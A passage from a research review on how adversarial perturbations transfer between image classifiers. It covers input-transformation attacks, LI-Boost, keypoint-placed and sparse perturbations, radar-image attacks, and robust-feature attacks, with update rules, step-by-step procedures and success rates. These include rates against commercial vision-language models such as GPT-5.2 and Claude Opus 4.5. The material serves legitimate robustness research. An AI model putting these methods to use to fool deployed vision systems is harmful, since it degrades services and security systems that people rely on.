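Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, challenge the trade-off more directly. They report that adding rotation- and scale-equivariant layers to small networks raised accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. A ten-layer network with only equivariant layers kept 65% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, but the L∞ budget was only 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels.

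The advantage is less consistent on images with added blur, noise, compression or similar damage. With the same budget, average accuracy was 7.3% for the ordinary network, 13.6% for one with a rotation branch and 3.0% for one with both rotation and scale branches. This last design had done best on undamaged images. At a budget of 0.04, all of them were below 0.3%. Wang, Uddin and colleagues compared network designs. Kamath and colleagues instead changed the range of rotations in training, and rotation-equivariant networks were among those that lost robustness as that range grew.

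## Do attacks transfer better when they exploit invariance?

A perturbation usually transfers better if the attacker computes it over several altered copies of the image. In one common test, an attack computed on a single copy fools seven unseen networks 34% of the time on average, and shuffling and rotating blocks of the image during the computation raises that rate to 85%. These attacks rely on the surrogate network's invariance, its tendency to give the altered copies the same label as the original. They don't use SIFT. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from invariance itself, because averaging over random noise also helps.

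### Why averaging over copies helps

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, compare computing a perturbation to training a network. The perturbation corresponds to the network's parameters, the surrogate to the training data and the target models to the test data. With only one surrogate, the training set has one example, so the perturbation overfits to that surrogate, as I-FGSM's did on ResNet-50.

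Attacking several networks at once reduces the problem, but it requires training each one. Lin and colleagues instead derive extra networks from a single trained one. They call a transformation T loss-preserving if the loss J satisfies J(T(x), y) ≈ J(x, y) for any image x with label y. Applying such a T to every image before passing it to the network f gives a new classifier, f′(x) = f(T(x)), which has about the same loss as f but different gradients.

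An input transformation attack averages the gradients of N such classifiers. In its usual form, each step computes

ḡ = (1/N) · Σₙ ∇ₓ J(f(Tₙ(xᵗ)), y)

gᵗ⁺¹ = μgᵗ + ḡ / ‖ḡ‖₁

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ⁺¹)).

The middle line adds momentum, a running total of earlier directions that keeps the attack from changing course at every step. The factor μ is usually 1. Without the transformations, this is MI-FGSM, the iterative attack I-FGSM with momentum, and most of the attacks below build on it. One step goes as follows:

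1. The attack draws N random transformations and applies each to the current perturbed image.
2. It runs the surrogate on every copy and computes the gradient of the loss.
3. It carries each gradient back through its transformation to the pixels of the original image. If a copy was shifted three pixels to the right, its gradient moves three pixels to the left.
4. It averages the gradients and adds the result to the momentum.
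5. It moves every pixel value by α in the direction of the momentum's sign and clips the image to the budget.

The attacker submits only the final image, which is upright and full-sized. Expectation over transformation also averages over transformed copies of an image, but it is meant to produce a perturbation that still works after the image is transformed.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of the benefit of averaging. Suppose that each entry of the gradient has a part that other networks share and a random part, typically four times as large, that differs from copy to copy. A single gradient then has the same sign as the shared part at about 60% of the pixel values. Averaging 20 copies makes the random part √20 times smaller, which raises the agreement to about 87%. The real benefit is probably smaller, because all the copies pass through the same weights and averaging doesn't remove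 quirks that appear in every copy.

However, averaging gradients over transformed images helps only if the surrogate is not perfectly invariant. If J(T(x), y) equaled J(x, y) for every image, including perturbed ones, the two losses would have the same gradient with respect to x, and averaging would return the gradient the attacker already had. A useful transformation changes the gradient but leaves the loss roughly unchanged.

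### Resizing, shifting and dimming

In its usual settings, DIM resizes and pads the image at only about half the steps, and changes the size by about a tenth at most. It computes only one gradient per step, so it averages gradients across steps, through momentum.

The translation-invariant method (TI) is meant to optimise the perturbation over shifted copies of the image. Computing a separate gradient for each shift would take too long, so TI blurs a single gradient, the same shortcut that Xiang and colleagues' estimator takes. This assumes that the gradient stays in place when the image moves. In an exactly shift-invariant network, the gradient would move with the image, and shifting it back would give the original gradient without any blur. The assumption therefore doesn't follow from the network's invariance.

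The Scale-Invariant Method (SIM), which Lin and colleagues introduced, does not use scale in SIFT's sense. Its copies are

Sᵢ(x) = x / 2ⁱ, with i running from 0 to m − 1,

and the division applies to the pixel values. The copies stay the same size and get dimmer. With the usual five copies, a pixel with a brightness of 200 takes the values 200, 100, 50, 25 and 12.5. (If the program first centres the pixel values on zero, the copies fade to mid-grey instead of black.) The closest thing in SIFT is the descriptor's normalisation for contrast.

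To check that networks tolerate this, Lin and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of 1,000 ImageNet pictures by factors from 0.1 to 2.0. The average loss of four networks hardly changed between 0.1 and 1.3. They don't know why, but suggest it may be because batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network. Their fifth copy is scaled by 1/16, or 0.0625, which is below the range they tested. In 2019, adding SIM to a momentum attack on Inception-v3 raised its success rate on Inception-v4 from 52.6% to 76.0%. Newer attacks have since far exceeded that rate.

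Admix keeps SIM's dimmed copies and adds a faint image from another class to each. Each copy is γ(x + ηx′), where x is the original, x′ is the added image, η is usually 0.2 and γ is the dimming factor. With three added images and five levels of dimming, a step takes 15 gradients. The method relies on the surrogate's output changing little under a faint overlay. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Boost Adversarial Transferability by Uniform Scale and Mix Mask Method*, object that the overlay isn't always faint. Where a pixel is 0.05 in the original and 0.9 in the other image, the overlay contributes 0.18, more than three times the original value.

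### Rearranging parts of the image

Later attacks transform each part of the image differently. The structure invariant attack (SIA) cuts the image into blocks, usually three by three, and applies a random transformation to each one, which preserves the overall layout. Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) also shuffles the blocks and rotates each by up to 24 degrees. Both average over 20 copies per step. BSR is meant to even out the regions that the surrogate attends to, since these differ between networks.

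*Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, International Conference on Computer Vision, 2025) introduces Spatial Invariance Diversity (SID). SID is based on the observation that a network recognises an object wherever it is in the picture, while most attacks leave it in one place. At each step, SID makes 20 copies of the image. It cuts each copy into four blocks and gives each block a 50% chance of being mixed with a shrunken version of the whole picture. It either averages the two or combines the block's coarse pattern with the shrunken picture's fine detail. It also randomly flips the image or its blocks from left to right. Then it shrinks the result and places it at a random position in a frame of the original size.

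This changes scale in SIFT's sense, but only slightly. The nth copy is 1 − 0.1·n/20 times the original width, so the sizes run from 99.5% down to 90%. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the smallest copy can shift by up to about 22 pixels.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, SID fooled four other ordinary convolutional networks 94.7% of the time on average, compared with 92.4% for BSR. The difference was larger on a vision transformer (58.1% against 47.0%) and on three networks trained on adversarial examples (67.9% against 45.3%). Zhou and colleagues also gave DIM the same number of image copies per step as SID, and found that shrinking and moving the image, without the blending, still transferred better than DIM. When they tested the parts separately, the blending, which puts extra copies of the object into the picture, contributed more on ordinary networks, while the shrinking and moving contributed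 more on the adversarially trained ones.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the copies should keep the picture's basic structure, so that a cat's legs stay below its body. BSR breaks this rule whenever it swaps an upper block with a lower one. It still transfers slightly better than SIA in the benchmark below, so the copies apparently don't have to look sensible to a person.

### Which gains hold under common settings

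The benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests most of these attacks under the same conditions as I-FGSM, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Its published averages include the surrogate, on which nearly every attack succeeds. The averages below exclude it and are calculated separately for the seven ordinary target networks and five defences. The gradient counts are for each method's usual settings.

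| Attack | What the copies change | Gradients per step | Seven targets | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | nothing | 1 | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| TI | position, by blurring the gradient | 1 | 31.1% | 37.7% |
| DIM | size and padding | 1 | 50.9% | 38.1% |
| SIM | brightness | 5 | 48.5% | 36.5% |
| Admix | brightness and a faint overlay | 15 | 61.1% | 41.7% |
| SIA | each block separately | 20 | 81.0% | 51.7% |
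| BSR | order and angle of blocks | 20 | 84.5% | 54.3% |

All the attacks except TI clearly beat MI-FGSM on ordinary networks. TI does worse than MI-FGSM on four of the seven networks and no better on a fifth, but it helps against four of the five defences. Its largest gain is against DiffPure, which uses an image-generating model to clean the picture before classifying it. TI raises the success rate there from 13.3% to 32.3%. TI's blurred gradient produces a coarser pattern, which may be harder to clean away.

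Errors that the networks would have made anyway inflate the defence figures for every attack. One adversarially trained network has an error rate of about 40% under the weakest attacks and 44.8% under BSR, so it would probably make most of these errors without the perturbation.

The number of copies also matters. The diversity ensemble method resizes the image much as DIM does but averages several copies per step, and reaches 76.4% on the seven targets, against 50.9% for DIM. Both attacks exploit the same kind of invariance, so the extra copies probably account for much of the difference. The number of copies isn't the only factor, since DIM does slightly better than SIM with a fifth of the gradients. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report how much computation each attack uses, and warn that many papers compare new methods only with weak ones. Several newer input transformation attacks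 do not beat the diversity ensemble method.

Averaging gradients can work without invariance to resizing or rotation. VMI-FGSM corrects its gradient using gradients at randomly perturbed copies of the image, and reaches 54.6%, more than DIM or SIM. Another attack of this kind, MEF, searches for perturbations around which the surrogate's loss stays high in every direction. It reaches 86.7%, slightly above BSR. The best attack in the benchmark, OPS, combines many transformations with random perturbations, and reaches 96.5% on the targets and 82.0% on the defences.

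The gains are smaller when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. With 300 steps, BSR makes the seven targets give the chosen label only 27.0% of the time. L2T, which learns the best combination of transformations during the attack, reaches 77.6%, so transformations can help here too. Xiaosen Wang, who co-wrote the benchmark, also worked on Admix, SIA and BSR, but not on OPS or L2T, the top two attacks in these comparisons.

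Altered copies of an image can replace extra surrogate networks to a large extent, though extra networks still help. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, ran attacks on one surrogate and on four at once, which allows a rough comparison. Against four transformers, MI-FGSM succeeded 19.9% of the time with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate and 57.0% with four convolutional networks. BSR, which uses 20 rearranged copies of the image, reached 73.7% with ResNet-50 alone, higher than MI-FGSM with four networks, and 91.6% with all four.

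### When more transformation lowers transfer

Adding more or stronger transformations can make an attack less effective. Wang, Ying and colleagues found that SIM's success rate falls when it uses too many copies of the image, because the later ones are nearly black. They propose spreading the brightness factors evenly between a lower and an upper limit, so that extra copies stay within that range instead of getting darker.

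SID works best with four blocks. When Zhou and colleagues cut the image into more, smaller blocks, transfer declined, and they suggest that the network can no longer recognise the tiny pictures inside them. Replacing too much of a block's coarse pattern also lowered the success rate.

Combining two methods can also reduce transfer to some targets. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, adding TI to SID lowered the success rate by 1.5 to 4.4 percentage points on all four ordinary convolutional networks. It raised the rate by 6.2 points on the transformer and by 6.6 to 17.3 points on the adversarially trained networks. An attacker who doesn't know the target therefore can't tell in advance whether to include TI.

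These results fit the two conditions for a useful transformation. A very mild transformation barely changes the gradient, so averaging has little to remove. A very strong one makes the image unrecognisable to the surrogate, so the gradient carries little information about the original image.

### Shifting the perturbation over a still image

All the attacks described so far transform the image and the perturbation together. Liu and Wang, whose paper first appeared in March 2025, keep the image fixed and move only the perturbation. They noticed that a network usually recognises a slightly shifted photograph, but that a perturbation often stops working if it is shifted a few pixels relative to the photograph it was made for.

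They call the share of small shifts after which the perturbation still works its local invariance. For an image x, a perturbation δ and a surrogate fₛ, it is

I(x, δ, k) = (1 / (2k + 1)²) · Σ 1[fₛ(x) ≠ fₛ(x + Γ(δ, i, j))],

where i and j each run from −k to k. Γ(δ, i, j) is the perturbation moved i pixels horizontally and j pixels vertically, with zeros filling the gap at the edge. The bracket counts 1 if the surrogate changes its label and 0 if it doesn't. With k = 5 there are 121 positions, including the original one, so a perturbation that works at 48 of them has a local invariance of about 0.40.

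Local invariance measures whether a perturbation still works after it loses its alignment with the object. A moving camera doesn't test this, because the object and the perturbation on it shift together in the frame and stay aligned. A printed sticker could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. High local invariance also means that the pattern's exact position matters little, whereas the argument for keypoints is that position matters a great deal.

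Liu and Wang measured the local invariance of a range of attacks on ResNet-50, using shifts of up to five pixels, and compared it with each attack's average success rate on nine ordinary networks. Attacks with higher local invariance generally succeeded more often. They don't give a correlation coefficient, but they publish figures for five of the attacks with shifts of up to six pixels.

The nine networks include the surrogate, and attacking the surrogate doesn't test transfer. For MI-FGSM, the surrogate's 94.9% raises the average from 28.2% to 35.6%. Without the surrogate, the correlation across the five attacks is still about 0.95. But five attacks is a very small sample, and one used a different surrogate from the others.

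Even a reliable correlation between local invariance and transfer could come from the strength of the attack. If an attack pushes an image far beyond the surrogate's decision boundary, it can still succeed after a shift weakens the perturbation's effect. The same strength may help it fool other networks. Local invariance would then be a sign of a strong attack, not the reason it transfers.

### Raising local invariance

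To test the idea more directly, Liu and Wang developed LI-Boost, which changes an existing attack so that its perturbations have higher local invariance. Their initial objective was to maximise the loss at the worst shift. They found this too hard to optimise and used the average over shifts instead:

maximise E[J(x + Γ(δ, i, j), y)] over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

At each step, LI-Boost draws 30 random shifts of up to six pixels, computes the gradient with the perturbation in each shifted position and averages the results. An exact average would take 169 gradients per step. The chance of a shift of n pixels is proportional to ln(7/n), so 38% of the draws are one-pixel shifts and 3% are six-pixel shifts. Drawing all distances equally often gave worse results, but they were still better than those of MI-FGSM.

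The table shows five attacks before and after the change. ILA targets the features in a middle layer of the surrogate, BPA alters how gradients travel back through it, and FPR adjusts the internals of a transformer. FPR uses ViT as its surrogate, and the other four use ResNet-50. The success rates are averages over the eight ordinary networks other than the surrogate.

| Attack | Local invariance | Success on eight targets | Seconds per image |
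|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 0.24 → 0.41 | 28.2% → 41.6% | 0.37 → 2.97 |
| ILA | 0.15 → 0.34 | 25.4% → 38.3% | 0.47 → 2.14 |
| FPR | 0.30 → 0.42 | 51.2% → 60.0% | 0.36 → 2.97 |
| BPA | 0.36 → 0.56 | 67.2% → 74.5% | 0.38 → 4.10 |
| BSR | 0.55 → 0.92 | 81.9% → 90.0% | 0.79 → 15.21 |

Local invariance and transfer both rise in every row. This is better evidence than the correlation, since each attack serves as its own control. Counting the surrogate among the targets would have reduced the improvement for MI-FGSM from 13.4 points to 12.2.

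The experiment still doesn't isolate local invariance as the cause, because Liu and Wang report that LI-Boost also flattens the loss around the perturbed image for all five attacks, and they cite earlier work linking flatness to transfer. Local invariance also can't be the only factor, since plain BPA has a lower local invariance than MI-FGSM with LI-Boost (0.36 against 0.41) but transfers far better (67.2% against 41.6%).

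LI-Boost also uses 30 times as many gradients per step as MI-FGSM. To rule this out as the explanation, Liu and Wang ran MI-FGSM for 300 steps instead of ten. Its success rate on Inception-v3 fell from 34.5% to 30.4%, while LI-Boost reached 45.3% with the same number of gradients, so using the extra computation for more steps doesn't help. A harder test is to compare LI-Boost with another method that averages gradients at each step. VMI-FGSM uses about 21 gradients per step, computed on images with random noise instead of shifted perturbations. In the same experiments, it reached 49.3% on the eight targets, compared with 41.6% for MI-FGSM with LI-Boost.

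LI-Boost improves on noise averaging alone, since adding it to VMI-FGSM raised the result from 49.3% to 62.6%. But the combination uses many more gradients than VMI-FGSM alone, and Liu and Wang matched the computation only for MI-FGSM. With BSR, adding LI-Boost raises the number of gradients per step from 20 to 600 if each of the 30 shifted perturbations gets its own 20 rearranged copies. Running BSR with 600 copies and no LI-Boost would show how much of the gain comes from the shifts.

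LI-Boost is also closer to TI than its different objective suggests. At the first step the perturbation is zero, so every shifted copy is the clean image. Shifting the gradients back and averaging them therefore blurs a single gradient, as TI does with a different kernel. The methods diverge from the second step, when LI-Boost computes gradients with the perturbation out of place. These later gradients may explain LI-Boost's advantage, since TI alone reached only 29.6% on the eight targets. Combining the two methods gave 34.1% and did worse than LI-Boost alone on every target.

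The size of the shifts matters too. Allowing shifts of one pixel helped, six pixels worked best, and larger shifts lowered transfer. Liu and Wang think this is because it becomes too difficult to find one pattern that works in so many positions.

### Where LI-Boost helps, and where it doesn't

The gains extend well beyond networks that resemble the surrogate. The table gives average success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

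| Targets | MI-FGSM | with LI-Boost | BSR | with LI-Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four convolutional networks | 36.6% | 51.1% | 90.2% | 95.0% |
| Four transformers | 19.9% | 32.2% | 73.7% | 85.0% |
| Nine defences | 21.4% | 28.1% | 50.5% | 61.3% |
| Three commercial image services | 55.4% | 63.7% | 81.9% | 87.7% |
| Twelve vision-language models | 30.3% | 35.7% | 58.6% | 66.5% |

Liu and Wang asked each of the twelve vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to name the main object with a single noun. The models include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Adding LI-Boost raised BSR's success rate from 62.2% to 70.0% of images for GPT-5.2 and from 68.2% to 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison has no figures for clean images, so some of the errors may be correct answers in different words, but this wouldn't explain why the rates rise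 with LI-Boost.

They also had six commercial models caption the clean and perturbed images, and used GPT-4o to score how closely each pair of captions matched. A score below 8 out of 10 counted as a successful attack. LI-Boost raised BSR's average success rate from 66.4% to 76.0%.

At smaller budgets of 8, 10 and 12 brightness levels, MI-FGSM with LI-Boost beat plain MI-FGSM with a budget two levels higher.

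LI-Boost helps less when an attack already searches for a flat region of the loss. It raised the success rate of PGN, which does this by penalising large gradients, only from 78.0% to 81.0% on the eight targets. When the surrogate was Visformer, a transformer, LI-Boost changed PGN's success rate by at most one percentage point on any target. This suggests that LI-Boost and the search for flatness have partly the same effect.

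SID with LI-Boost had the highest average success rate of any single-surrogate attack in Liu and Wang's experiments. It fooled the eight ordinary networks 93.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for SID alone and 81.9% for BSR. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues doesn't include SID or LI-Boost.

Strong adversarial training still stops most of these attacks. Against MIMIR, a defence that trains a transformer on adversarial examples, LI-Boost raised MI-FGSM's success rate only from 6.7% to 7.2%. SID with LI-Boost reached 17.0%, and 22.4% when it generated perturbations from four surrogates together.

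## Do perturbations placed at keypoints fool other networks?

A perturbation at a SIFT keypoint might transfer if other networks relied on the same part of the image. Wicker and colleagues suggested a similar idea in the SIFT paper, but they never tried a perturbation found on one network against another. The closest published test perturbs radar images at keypoints. Its abstract reports good transfer but doesn't show that the keypoints are the reason. Other experiments confine a perturbation to a few pixels or to one region, and their results depend at least as much on the perturbation's strength, size and pattern as on its position.

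### What nearly orthogonal gradients imply

The SIFT paper suggests that transfer may depend on the image and not on any one network's gradient. This idea rests on a measurement in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016). Liu, Chen and colleagues compared the gradients of five ImageNet networks on 100 photographs and found average cosines between 0.01 and 0.04. A cosine of 1 means two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

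Small cosines still matter in a space with so many dimensions. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, two random directions typically have a cosine of about plus or minus 0.0026. The measured averages are all positive and about 4 to 15 times that size. In the earlier example, two gradients whose signs agree at 52% of the values have a cosine of 0.04, the top of the measured range, and that was enough for a perturbation computed on one network to affect the other.

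Liu and colleagues found that untargeted perturbations computed from one network's gradients transfer to others: the other four networks misclassified between 61% and 95% of the images. Random noise fooled them much less often. They also mapped how each network labels a photograph of an anemone fish as the image is changed along VGG-16's gradient or in a random direction. The five networks' decision boundaries nearly coincided, and the networks made mistakes after smaller changes along VGG-16's gradient than in the random direction. This is only one photograph, but it shows that changing an image in a direction almost at right angles to a network's own gradient can still easily make that network misclassify it.

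A more direct test is to change how closely two networks' gradients align and see whether transfer changes too. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes such a test with 16 pairs of small digit classifiers. Training pushed the two classifiers' gradients to be parallel in eight pairs and perpendicular in the other eight. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports the same trend for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

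Aligning the gradients affected transfer, so transfer doesn't depend only on the image. But the digit experiment used a gradient attack, whose perturbations follow the surrogate's gradient by design, so it doesn't rule out that a search without gradients might find a different kind of perturbation. The 17% is also still unexplained.

### Keypoints in radar images

*General Sparse Adversarial Attack Method for SAR Images Based on Keypoints* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether perturbations at keypoints fool other networks. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from reflected microwaves, and a network can identify the vehicles in it. The attack is meant to prevent an adversary's network from recognising what such images show.

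The attack uses a generator, a network trained to produce perturbations, to set the strength of the changes within a fixed limit. A separate keypoint extractor selects their positions, which makes the perturbation sparse. Gao and colleagues tested the attack on two radar image datasets, MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR. According to the abstract, it beat current advanced methods and also fooled networks of different types.

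The abstract doesn't name the keypoint extractor or the rival attacks, and it gives no transfer rates. It also doesn't mention a comparison with positions other than keypoints, so the transfer may come from the generator. Generators can transfer well without keypoints. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes one called TTP as the state of the art for making other networks give a chosen label. The radar attack's design would make it easy to run a control by retraining the generator with the same number of randomly placed points and the same limit on strength.

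The choice of extractor can affect which part of the scene the attack changes, because radar pictures are covered in speckle, a grainy pattern caused by interference between reflections. SIFT detects local contrast, so it might mark many grains on the ground, whereas an extractor designed for radar might mark mostly the vehicle.

### Perturbing one region of a radar image

In *Transferability Analysis of Adversarial Examples in CNN-based SAR Image Classification* (2025), Kim, Han and colleagues at Korea University measured how transfer depends on which part of the scene is perturbed. They divided MSTAR images of ten types of military vehicle into the vehicle, its shadow and the speckled background. Using VGG16 as the surrogate, they ran four white-box attacks, each confined to one region at a time. They then selected 100 examples per class that fooled VGG16 and tested them on seven networks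 of other designs.

| Region perturbed | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Background | 33.32% |
| Shadow | 8.64% |
| Vehicle | 4.88% |

Every example Kim and colleagues tested had already fooled the surrogate, VGG16, so failure on the surrogate doesn't explain the low rate for the vehicle. They think the vehicle holds the most information about the class, so a perturbation there fits too closely to how the surrogate uses that information. If they are right, this counts against placing perturbations at keypoints on the object.

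A simpler explanation is that the background is much larger than the vehicle. When every pixel can change by the same amount, a perturbation that covers more pixels can push the network's output further, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model. Kim and colleagues report no control for size, such as perturbing a patch of background as large as the vehicle. Size could also explain their finding that perturbing the vehicle and shadow together works better than perturbing the vehicle alone.

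In the same study, perturbing the whole picture with FGSM and PGD gave a transfer rate averaging 61.05 percentage points higher than perturbing only the vehicle. With DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, the difference was 2.23 points. Averaging these two differences and adding the 4.88% for the vehicle gives an estimated average of about 36.5% for the whole picture. Perturbing the background alone therefore gives about nine tenths of the transfer.

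DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack both look for the smallest perturbation that fools the network, and they transferred poorly even when they could change every pixel. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of steps, which would fit the perturbation more closely to the surrogate. Another possible reason is that a minimal perturbation moves the image only just across the surrogate's decision boundary, so a network with a slightly different boundary still classifies it correctly.

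These results are hard to reconcile with those of Gao and colleagues if the keypoints lie mostly on the vehicle, where Kim and colleagues found the least transfer. The difference could come from the generator, from keypoints that fall mostly on the background, or from a larger change per pixel, since Kim and colleagues limited FGSM and PGD to 8 brightness levels out of 255.

### Changing a few pixels of a photograph

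On ordinary photographs, perturbations that change only a few values can transfer to other networks without using keypoints. In *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025) start with an I-FGSM perturbation, which changes almost every value, then optimise it to change as few values as possible while keeping the network's answer wrong. They chose to start from I-FGSM partly because different networks tend to learn similar decision boundaries.

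The table shows how often several sparse attacks fooled each network on ImageNet photographs, with VGG-19 as the surrogate.

| Attack | VGG-19 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, Lou and colleagues | 99.9% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 55.1% |
| BruSLeAttack | 94.4% | 89.4% | 56.7% | 51.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.2% | 84.6% | 55.6% | 47.5% |
| Sparse-RS | 96.0% | 85.2% | 46.8% | 48.2% |
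| Homotopy | 87.6% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 9.8% |
| GreedyFool | 19.2% | 10.6% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

Attacks transfer most easily from VGG-19 to VGG-16, which has almost the same design, but the best attack also fooled the two ResNets more than half the time. Sparse-RS, which picks its pixels at random, fooled them nearly half the time, so a sparse perturbation doesn't need a feature detector to transfer.

Some of these successes may not be transfer in the usual sense, because VGG-16 may simply be easy to fool with strong changes to scattered pixels. With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, six of the eight rival attacks fooled VGG-16 on more than 80% of images, and the new attack reached 87.6%. Moving the same changes to random positions would test this explanation, but the transfer comparison doesn't include that test. Ordinary misclassification can't explain all the errors, because GreedyFool's success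 rates on the same networks are so low.

The transfer table also doesn't show how many colour values each attack changed. In a separate test on VGG-16, fooling the network on every image took an average of 57 changed values for the new attack, 758 for Sparse-RS and 1,392 for the least sparse attack. (Lin, Lou and colleagues call these pixels, but their percentages match the number of colour values.) If the numbers differed as widely in the transfer test, the comparison was not fair. The Sparse-RS figure is also surprisingly high, because in its developers' own test on the closely related VGG-16-BN, changing 150 pixels, or at most 450 values, was always enough.

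The SIFT-guided search looks for the smallest change that makes the network err and stops there, which is a disadvantage for transfer unrelated to the use of keypoints. In the four VGG16 examples, the wrong label often had only a narrow lead. The network called the pinwheel a radio telescope with 21% confidence, and its confidence in the wrong labels for the ice lolly and the shark was 30% and 42%. With 1,000 possible labels, 21% can be enough to win, but a second network could easily give a different answer.

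Liu and colleagues' results suggest that transfer depends heavily on the size of the perturbation. Very small perturbations, with a root-mean-square change of 1.2 to 1.6 brightness levels, always fooled the network they came from but fooled the others at most 16% of the time. Perturbations of about 23 levels, more than the common L∞ budget of 16 allows, fooled the others 61% to 95% of the time. These sizes don't carry over directly to a sparse attack, which makes large changes to a few pixels. But a fair test of keypoints should let the search continue until the surrogate is confident in the wrong label, because otherwise poor transfer might only mean that the search stopped too early.

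### Networks that look in different places

The position of a perturbation matters more clearly when the attacker wants other networks to give a particular wrong label. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a targeted perturbation computed on one network made another network give the chosen label at most 5% of the time. Perturbations computed on four networks at once made a fifth network give the chosen label on 11% to 46% of images.

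Zeng and colleagues argue that targeted attacks transfer poorly because networks associate the target label with different parts of the image. They used Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to map the regions that contribute most to a given label. They cite earlier work showing that the maps for an image's true label tend to overlap between networks, but they found that the maps for a target label vary widely. In one example, they used VGG16 to alter a picture so that it would be classified as a marmoset, a small monkey. VGG16's map for that label was strongest on the lower part of a crown of flowers, while ResNet-50's was strongest in the lower right of the picture. The attack failed on all three other networks they tried.

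Their solution is to put signs of the target object all over the image. Each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. It divides the image into 16 blocks, four by four, and picks nine of them at random.
2. It makes nine pictures that each keep one of these blocks and fill the rest with the dataset's average colour.
3. It computes a gradient that pushes these nine pictures and the full image towards the same target label.

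The table shows how often, on average, four other networks gave the attacker's chosen label with an L∞ budget of 16/255. Logit and CFM are existing targeted attacks, and the plain attack uses the usual training loss.

| Surrogate | Attack | Without the blocks | With the blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | plain | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| VGG16 | Logit | 7.7% | 15.2% |
| Inception-v3 | Logit | 2.1% | 8.4% |
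| ResNet-50 | Logit | 38.6% | 49.7% |
| ResNet-50 | CFM | 60.9% | 69.8% |

To check their explanation, Zeng and colleagues measured how much of the other network's most important area lay inside the surrogate's. With VGG16 as the surrogate, adding the blocks to the plain attack raised this share from 0.38 to 0.65 for ResNet-50 and from 0.25 to 0.50 for Inception-v3. But the share also rises if the surrogate's area gets larger, and an area covering the whole image would score 1. The increase therefore shows that the perturbation reaches more of the areas important to other networks, but not that the networks' important areas have become more alike.

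The new attack also uses ten pictures per step instead of one, and averaging gradients over several altered copies improves transfer by itself. To separate the two effects, the comparison should include a version with ten full-sized copies that differ in some other way, such as slight resizing.

If the explanation is right, concentrating a targeted perturbation on a few strong keypoints is a poor choice, because the other network may rely on different parts of the image. Keypoints could still help in an untargeted attack, where networks tend to rely on the same parts of the object, but points spread over the object without SIFT might work just as well.

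An attack may also fail to transfer between networks that use the same region of an image. Kim and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for VGG16 and AlexNet from a radar image in which only the vehicle was perturbed. The perturbation clearly changed VGG16's classification and its map of that area, but it barely affected AlexNet's map, and AlexNet still identified the vehicle correctly. Transfer must also depend on which features each network uses within the region.

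### Fragile features and robust features

Here a feature means any pattern in an image that helps to predict its label, whether or not a person would notice it. A feature is robust if it still helps after an attacker has made a small change to the image. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature that gives an image x the value f(x) is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if

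E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where γ is some positive number and the minimum is over all permitted perturbations δ. A useful feature that fails this test is fragile, or non-robust.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), gave the best-known evidence that perturbations use fragile features. They made small changes to training pictures until a network gave each one a chosen wrong label, then relabelled each picture to match. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on them did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that are correlated with those classes in ordinary photographs.

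This may explain why attacks transfer. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same fragile features, so a perturbation that exploits these features in one network can affect another. Ilyas and colleagues compared several network designs and found that the ones that learned more from the mislabelled pictures were also easier to fool with transferred perturbations.

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon trained surrogate networks to resist small adversarial perturbations, which discourages a network from relying on fragile features. Targeted attacks computed on these slightly robust surrogates transferred much better than those computed on ordinary ones, even from convolutional networks to transformers.

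The two findings are compatible. Networks can share enough fragile features for some perturbations to transfer, and share robust features more widely. An attack that changes robust features would then work on more networks than one that changes fragile features.

The Robust Feature Coverage Attack (RFCoA), from *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2025), applies this idea. It compresses pictures of the target class into a list of features, then adjusts the features until three networks still recognise the picture rebuilt from them, even with added noise. It blends these features into the clean image, mainly where the image's own features matter most for the correct label. A mask removes the parts of the change that the attack doesn't need.

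The attack was computed on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121. The table averages the published success rates over the nine other networks, for 1,000 digital images and for 100 prints photographed from 10 centimetres. An attack succeeds if the network gives the target label.

| Attack | Type | Digital | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFCoA | robust features | 56% | 44% |
| CleanSheet | perturbation | 40% | 19% |
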